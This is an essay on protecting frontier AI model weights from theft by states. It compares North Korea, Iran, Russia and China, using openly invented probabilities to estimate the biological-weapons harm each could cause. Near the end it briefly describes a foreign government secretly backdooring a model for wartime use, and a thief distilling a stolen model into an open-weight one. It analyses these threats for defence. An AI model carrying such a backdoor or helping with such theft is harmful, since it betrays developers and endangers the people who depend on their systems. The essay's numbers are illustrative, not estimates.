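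*Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the reactor was almost finished and well suited to making material for nuclear weapons. US intelligence agencies concluded long ago that North Korea had helped to build it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*. The IAEA had similar information in 2011, but Grossi said that nobody had asked the agency to investigate the connection further. The reactor's existence is settled, but the public case for North Korea's role still rests largely on intelligence.

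The evidence of chemical cooperation comes mainly from the UN Panel of Experts (2018), which monitored sanctions on North Korea. It investigated more than 40 previously unreported shipments to Syria between 2012 and 2017 that were linked to front companies for the Syrian agency that developed missiles and chemical weapons. One government told the panel that in 2016 a North Korean delegation had supplied valves and thermometers suitable for a chemical weapons program, and that North Korean technicians were still working at Syrian chemical weapons and missile sites. Syria replied that the only North Koreans in the country were sports coaches.

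The panel also inspected two seized cargoes of acid-resistant tiles, enough to cover 5,000 square metres, that a Chinese firm had shipped to a Syrian company. Another government believed the tiles were part of a North Korean contract, but the panel had no copy of the contract, and the tiles were not on any export-control list. They are weaker evidence than the reports about technicians, which came from a government with its own intelligence.

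North Korea was apparently willing to supply a friendly government with at least parts and expertise for banned weapons. Parachini found no evidence that it had passed nuclear, chemical or biological capabilities to armed groups such as Hamas or Hezbollah, although both have received its conventional weapons. However, a weak biological program would have little to sell, and Syria stopped being a likely customer when its government fell in December 2024. The money may not be tempting either. The five shipments that included the tiles were worth about $320,000, while the October 2026 theft from Binance took about $6.3 billion. A reactor would have cost far more than the tiles, but few governments would buy one secretly.

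If North Korea stole a model, it could sell the weights more easily than it could sell a weapon. The weights would fit on a few drives, and North Korea would keep its own copy. A buyer that could not break into an AI company could get the model this way, so the danger would no longer depend on Kim's own intentions. But the buyer would have to value the stolen copy more than a free open-weight model, and each sale would increase the chance of discovery.

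### What North Korea would use a stolen model for

North Korea has shown much more interest in money, hacking and conventional arms than in biology.

| Use | Evidence of interest | What the model would build on |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking and theft | Billions of dollars stolen; signs that Kimsuky already runs AI locally | Thousands of hackers with a long record of success |
| Conventional arms | Stolen warship and submarine files; attack drones that use AI | Working factories and military engineers |
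| Nuclear weapons and missiles | Frequent missile tests and a growing arsenal | Experienced teams and Russian help |
| Biological weapons | American assessments, with little public proof | Laboratories of unknown quality |

In April 2016 North Korean hackers took about 40,000 documents from a South Korean shipbuilder, 60 of them classified, according to the UN Panel of Experts. Some concerned a technique for launching missiles from submarines, so North Korea has already used hackers to fill gaps in a weapons program. State media reported that in March 2025 Kim Jong Un watched a test of AI-equipped attack drones and said unmanned equipment and AI should have top priority in modernising the armed forces. *Nuclear Arsenal of North Korea*, a page on a military statistics website, also lists AI-enabled unmanned systems among the aims of the country's military plan for 2026 to 2030. There is no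 comparable public statement or theft involving biological weapons.

North Korea's hackers would probably use a stolen model before its weapons scientists did, because the hackers would already have it and could see results within weeks. They could also need far more computing power than North Korea is likely to have. Serving 50 weapons scientists would take one or two eight-accelerator servers. If all 8,400 hackers that South Korea counted in 2024 used the model as heavily as the scientists, they would need about 146 servers, or nearly 1,200 accelerators. A tenth of them would need about 15 servers.

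Letting a weapons institute use a model stolen for hacking would take little computing power away from the hackers, because the institute would need only a small share and its scientists could work at night, when demand was lower. It is less clear whether Kim would then give the biological program the people, equipment and protection it needed. Given North Korea's other priorities, the program would probably have to wait.

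### Iran after the strikes

Iran cannot rely on nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so in principle it has more reason than North Korea to want a substitute. Before Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. In September 2026, the agency reported no progress in its dealings with Iran, according to Al-Monitor (2026), so outsiders know little about what survived the strikes.

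Iran's leaders have also cited religion as a reason not to build such weapons. In 2010 Ali Khamenei, then the supreme leader, told a disarmament conference in Tehran that Islam forbids the use of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. After that statement, admitting to a biological program would embarrass Iran, especially since its diplomats so often recall Iraq's chemical attacks. But Khamenei condemned use more plainly than research or possession, and a government can reinterpret or replace a religious ruling.

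Iran's past behaviour suggests that such rulings weaken under pressure. Iranian officials say that Ruhollah Khomeini, Khamenei's predecessor, opposed chemical weapons on religious grounds during the war with Iraq, yet Iran at least filled shells with mustard agent during that war. In 2024 Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said that Iran would have to change its nuclear doctrine if it faced a threat to its existence. The rulings are therefore evidence of reluctance, but they cannot be relied on to stop Iran from seeking biological weapons.

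Military defeat could push Iran towards biological weapons. Its missiles, its allied militias and its ability to build a nuclear weapon quickly all failed to prevent the attacks of 2025 and 2026. Parachini notes that a biological program needs less space than a nuclear one and can share buildings with civilian work. It would therefore be harder to find and bomb, which might appeal to leaders who expected another war.

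The same defeat could also discourage Iran from seeking biological weapons. Israel has repeatedly found and killed Iranian scientists and commanders, so Iran's leaders could not trust that a new weapons program would stay secret. If it were discovered, it would give Israel and the United States a reason to attack again and would embarrass the governments that still support Iran. A secret program also would not deter another attack.

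Defeat seems more likely to increase Iran's interest in nuclear weapons than in biological ones. Iran's leaders can see that the United States has bombed Iran but not North Korea, which has nuclear warheads and publicizes them. They also need to replace missiles, air defences and drones, and a stolen model could help engineers do that even if no one had decided to start a biological program.

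## Whether advanced weapons states make the stronger case

Russia and China are much better placed to steal a model than North Korea or Iran, and American agencies think Russia's biological weapons program is far ahead of North Korea's. Where biological weapons are concerned, North Korea could plausibly be the main reason for a developer to raise the security of its weights from SL3 to SL4, but Russia is probably the larger reason for going beyond SL4.

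### American findings on Russia and China

The U.S. State Department judges Russia and China very differently, though people often mention them together as advanced biological weapons states. In its April 2025 report, it assesses that Russia has an offensive program and absorbed the Soviet one instead of dismantling it. Renovation continued in 2024 at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, that once developed viruses as weapons. Russia has never mentioned its defence ministry's sites in its yearly reports to other BWC members, and Russian law makes it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet program.

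A country could renovate a virus institute for defensive research, so the American finding must depend largely on intelligence that outsiders cannot check. RFE/RL's *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets* (September 2026) adds a little to the public record by linking a closed scientific facility to an institute accused of developing biological weapons for the Russian military. That link does not establish what the staff on the island do.

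The department believes that China had a weapons program from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s, and it has no information showing that China destroyed or converted what was left. It does not accuse China of running a program now, but it is concerned about toxin and biotechnology research at Chinese military medical institutions. This is closer to its finding on Iran than to the one on Russia. US intelligence agencies said in March 2026 that China could probably produce and use traditional biological agents, but a country can have that ability without a weapons program.

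Both governments reject the accusations. Russia says it ended the Soviet program, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. It also accuses others. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that in June the Russian defence ministry said newly declassified American documents supported its claims about military research at US-funded laboratories in Ukraine. The ministry pointed to a map of laboratories that had studied dangerous pathogens. Public health laboratories study the same pathogens, so the map is weak evidence of weapons work, and it has no bearing on what Russia's own institutes do.

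China dismissed the American report as "groundless vilification" in the Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on April 25, 2025* (2025). The ministry's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) says that China has always met its obligations, has filed a yearly report since 1989 and wants the treaty to have a verification mechanism. Support for verification counts in China's favour, though China risks little by offering it while members remain far from agreeing on a mechanism. The State Department complains that the yearly reports have never disclosed the old program or the current research on marine toxins.

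### How much better they are at stealing

Russia and China have shown several of the abilities that North Korea and Iran appear to lack. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden a backdoor in updates to network software from SolarWinds, an American company. About 18,000 customers installed it, and the hackers then spied for months on a small selection of them, including US government departments. Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon got into several American telephone companies and reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. North Korea has attacked suppliers too, but it has no publicly known equivalent of the Salt Typhoon operation.

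China also has many more possible insiders. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. The files were design documents rather than weights, but the case shows that an insider can take valuable AI secrets from a leading developer. Dawn reports that in 2025 US intelligence agencies called China the top military and cyber threat and said it was trying to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030.

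RAND's top tier of attacker, OC5, covers the few top-priority operations of states such as China and Russia. SL4 security should stop most of their ordinary operations, so either state would have to make the theft one of its top priorities. Both might consider a frontier model worth that effort.

### What a model could give to experts

The usual reason for ranking North Korea above Russia rests on an uncertain assumption, that Russia already employs the specialists whom a model would imitate. A Soviet weapons scientist who was 35 in 1990 would be 71 now. If the State Department is right that the program continued, Russia has trained successors, but outsiders do not know how much tacit knowledge the older generation passed on.

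Even a program with excellent staff could use a model to design new weapons. A model may produce a hundred ideas of which only two are any good. A strong program has the laboratories and experience to find those two, while a weak one could waste years on the rest. According to Defense One (2026), US intelligence agencies in 2024 described a hypothetical role for AI in developing new chemical weapons that could make China's or Russia's military more competitive.

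A model that met Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. It could still help a state that employs such specialists, because even Russia can have only a few of them and could run many copies of the model at once.

A small relative improvement to a strong program can also matter more than a large one to a weak program. If a model triples a weak program's chance of completing a weapon, from 2 to 6 percent, and raises a strong program's chance from 60 to 66 percent, the strong program gains six percentage points and the weak one gains four. But a state that already has usable biological weapons may do little more harm with another. To add much harm, the new weapon would have to do something the old ones could not, such as defeat existing vaccines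 and treatments.

China has less need to steal a model for this purpose. The State Department thinks China can probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work with biological weapons applications, and Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. A stolen model would help China only if it could do things these tools can't, and only if China's leaders wanted such weapons.

In 2026 Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official, recommended denying Russia, China and North Korea access to capable models. Weber also believes North Korea's program is advanced, so his recommendation does not depend on the idea that weak programs gain the most. On that view, North Korea belongs on the list because its program is dangerous, as Russia's is. The recommendation covers more than theft, since a state can also get access through false accounts or a free download.

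### A simple calculation

Multiplying five quantities gives a rough estimate of the harm that weight theft by one state would cause over the next ten years:

Expected deaths = chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds × added chance of a usable weapon × chance of use × deaths if used

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The "added chance" is the increase over the state's chance with free models and everything else available to it. It also accounts for the possibility that the hackers never share the model with the weapons scientists. For Russia, which may already have usable weapons, it means the added chance of a new weapon that Russia could not otherwise have made. "Use" includes accidental release.

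All the inputs below are invented. Russia represents the advanced states because the United States does not accuse China of having a current program.

| | North Korea | Iran | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt | 30% | 15% | 80% |
| Chance of success at SL3 | 40% | 25% | 90% |
| Chance of success at SL4 | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Added chance of a usable weapon | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of use | 5% | 5% | 2% |
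| Deaths if used | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| **Expected deaths at SL3** | 120 | 9 | 72 |
| **Expected deaths at SL4** | 30 | 2 | 40 |
| **Deaths prevented by moving to SL4** | 90 | 7.5 | 32 |

For North Korea at SL3, for example, the calculation is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 120 deaths. This is an average over many possible futures. The theft leads to no deaths in nearly all of them and to a million deaths in about one in 8,300.

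North Korea ranks first at SL3 and Russia ranks first at SL4, although neither weapons program has changed. The order changes because SL4 stops three-quarters of the North Korean attempts that would have succeeded at SL3, but fewer than half of the Russian ones. A developer deciding whether to pay for SL4 should look at the last row, because SL4 cannot prevent thefts that would succeed despite it. North Korea accounts for about 70 percent of the deaths that the upgrade prevents. Russia accounts for more than half of the remaining deaths, which only protection stronger than SL4 could reduce.

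China would rank near Iran. Moving to SL4 would prevent about six deaths if China had the same figures as Russia except for an added chance of 0.1 percent, to reflect that it has no confirmed program.

### Which assumptions reverse the ranking

The next table changes one input at a time and recalculates the deaths that moving from SL3 to SL4 would prevent.

| Change | North Korea | Russia | Larger |
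|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 32 | North Korea |
| North Korea's chance of an attempt falls from 30% to 10% | 30 | 32 | Russia |
| North Korea's chance of success at SL4 rises from 10% to 30% | 30 | 32 | Russia |
| North Korea's added chance of a weapon falls from 2% to 0.5% | 22.5 | 32 | Russia |
| North Korea's chance of use falls from 5% to 1% | 18 | 32 | Russia |
| Russia's chance of an attempt rises from 80% to 100% | 90 | 40 | North Korea |
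| Russia's chance of success at SL4 rises from 50% to 85% | 90 | 4 | North Korea |
| Russia's added chance of a weapon rises from 0.5% to 2% | 90 | 128 | Russia |
| Russia's chance of use rises from 2% to 5% | 90 | 80 | North Korea |
| Deaths from a Russian weapon rise from 1 million to 5 million | 90 | 160 | Russia |

North Korea's lead over Russia disappears if any of several inputs is wrong by a factor of about three, and informed people could easily disagree by more than that about how much a model would add to either country's program. The lead depends most on the assumption that a model helps North Korea four times as much as Russia. Russia would come first if a model helped both equally.

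The evidence on North Korea's priorities best supports the second row, because a team sent to steal a model cannot rob exchanges at the same time. But an attempt would be more likely if hackers wanted the model for their own work.

If better open-weight models halved the added chance for North Korea, Iran and Russia alike, North Korea would still rank first, but SL4 would prevent only half as many deaths. The substitution argument therefore weakens the overall biological case for SL4 more than it weakens North Korea's place in it, unless open-weight models help weak programs more than strong ones. That is quite possible, because these models already provide ordinary troubleshooting but may be much less useful for designing something new.

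Iran's low rank is more secure. Iran would match North Korea only if one of its inputs were 12 times larger. If Iran's leaders ordered the start of a biological program, the added chance could rise by that much, but Iran's scientists would still depend less on a model than North Korea's.

The calculation treats each state as acting alone, which may be its most misleading simplification.

### Stolen weights can spread

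A weaker state could get the weights from whoever stole them first. With the invented figures, Russia has a 40 percent chance of obtaining the weights at SL4 (80 percent × 50 percent), while North Korea has a 3 percent chance of stealing them itself. If a Russian copy had a 10 percent chance of reaching North Korea while it was still better than any free model, North Korea would have a 4 percent chance of getting the weights through Russia, more than its chance of stealing them. A defence that stopped every North Korean hacker but not Russia would not reduce that 4 percent.

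Counting the resulting North Korean weapons as a consequence of Russian theft would double the deaths attributed to Russia, to 144 at SL3 and 80 at SL4. Moving to SL4 would then prevent 64 deaths from Russian theft, still fewer than the 90 it would prevent from North Korea's own thefts. The Russian figure would be the larger one if the chance of Russia passing on the weights were above about 18 percent.

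Secrets have spread in this way before. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. The next month, hackers whom the US government identified as North Korean used one of those tools in WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world. They did not have to break into the agency themselves. Libya similarly bought a nuclear warhead design of Chinese origin from the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, and handed it over when it gave up its nuclear program.

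Russia or China might share a stolen model deliberately. ThePrint's *US annual threat assessment focuses on Iran, Pakistan, China and Russia* (2026) reports that American agencies think selective cooperation among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea makes each more threatening. But Statement's *US Warns of Evolving Terror Threats as Islamist Groups Adapt* reports that the agencies also think the term "alliance of adversaries" exaggerates how closely the four work together. Russia already gives North Korea missile technology in return for help in Ukraine, and a model would be much easier to hand over than a missile. China has good reason to refuse because it shares a border with North Korea and would suffer from an accidental outbreak there.

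An accidental leak may be more likely than a gift. A stolen model is most useful when many people can run it, so a thief would probably copy it to several institutes and companies. These might not protect it as well as the developer did, and a careless employee at any of them could leak it. If someone posted the file online, terrorists could download it as easily as North Korea could, and SL4 security at the original developer would no longer help.

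The thief could also spread the model's abilities without releasing the file. A company with a stolen copy could generate as many answers as it liked, without being monitored, and use them to train an open-weight model. Developers already accuse Chinese companies of doing this with answers from hosted models, but in those cases the developers can at least close the accounts.

Delay makes all of these routes less useful. Open-weight models are four to eight months behind frontier models in general ability, so a copy that took a year to reach North Korea might add nothing to what the country could already download. Onward spread matters most if the copied model has abilities that open-weight developers have deliberately left out, or if the frontier companies pull further ahead.

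### The case without biology

Most proposals for protecting weights against states do not depend on the threat of biological weapons. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* argues for protection mainly because defence agencies, software developers and cybersecurity systems increasingly rely on AI. The essay covers sabotage as well as theft. A foreign government could secretly put a backdoor in a model for use in a war. Since this would not reduce the company's profits in peacetime, the company would have too little reason to pay for protection. Nevo proposes developing the tools for SL5 now and deciding later whether to use them, starting with small government sites that run models but do not train them. Full-scale data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars.

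*AI Security Priorities* reports a similar judgment from more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society, who ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the top priority. Such a strategy would probably work better on China, which trades heavily with the United States, than on North Korea, which is already under almost every available sanction. Physical protection matters more against states that further penalties would hardly affect.

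The race to build more capable AI is a strong reason to keep weights from China, but it hardly applies to North Korea. China has the engineers and many of the chips it would need to build on stolen weights. Google DeepMind (2025) recommends particularly high security for models that can do AI research, and it recommends SL4 only for models that can fully automate the work of its own researchers. The SL4 recommendation does not depend on the risk of biological weapons.

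Hacking is a weaker reason to protect weights from North Korea than you would expect from its record of theft. The productivity gain that Recorded Future suggests would be worth $400 million to $600 million a year at 2025 levels. In the invented figures, SL4 lowers North Korea's chance of obtaining the weights from 12 to 3 percent, so it would prevent an average of $36 million to $54 million a year in thefts, which is far too little to justify an expensive upgrade. The danger from Russia and China is greater because they might use a better hacking model against power grids or government networks. However, they will be able to do some of the same damage with free models that are several months behind.

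Anthropic's commitments also show that concern about biological weapons currently does little to bring about protection against state attackers. Williams and Freund report that the company promises at least ASL-3 protection for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. ASL-3 does not cover targeted state operations. For models that automate AI research, Anthropic instead commits to pursue the security goals in its public roadmap.

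The case for SL5 would therefore be almost as strong without biology. The case for SL4 would still hold for models that can automate AI research or carry out serious cyberattacks, which in practice include many of the best general models. It would be much weaker for a specialised model that was dangerous mainly because of its skill in biology, and for an older frontier model that rivals had overtaken but that was still better at biology than any freely available model. For those two kinds of model, a developer that stopped worrying about North Korea and Russia's weapons scientists would have little reason to pay for more than SL3.
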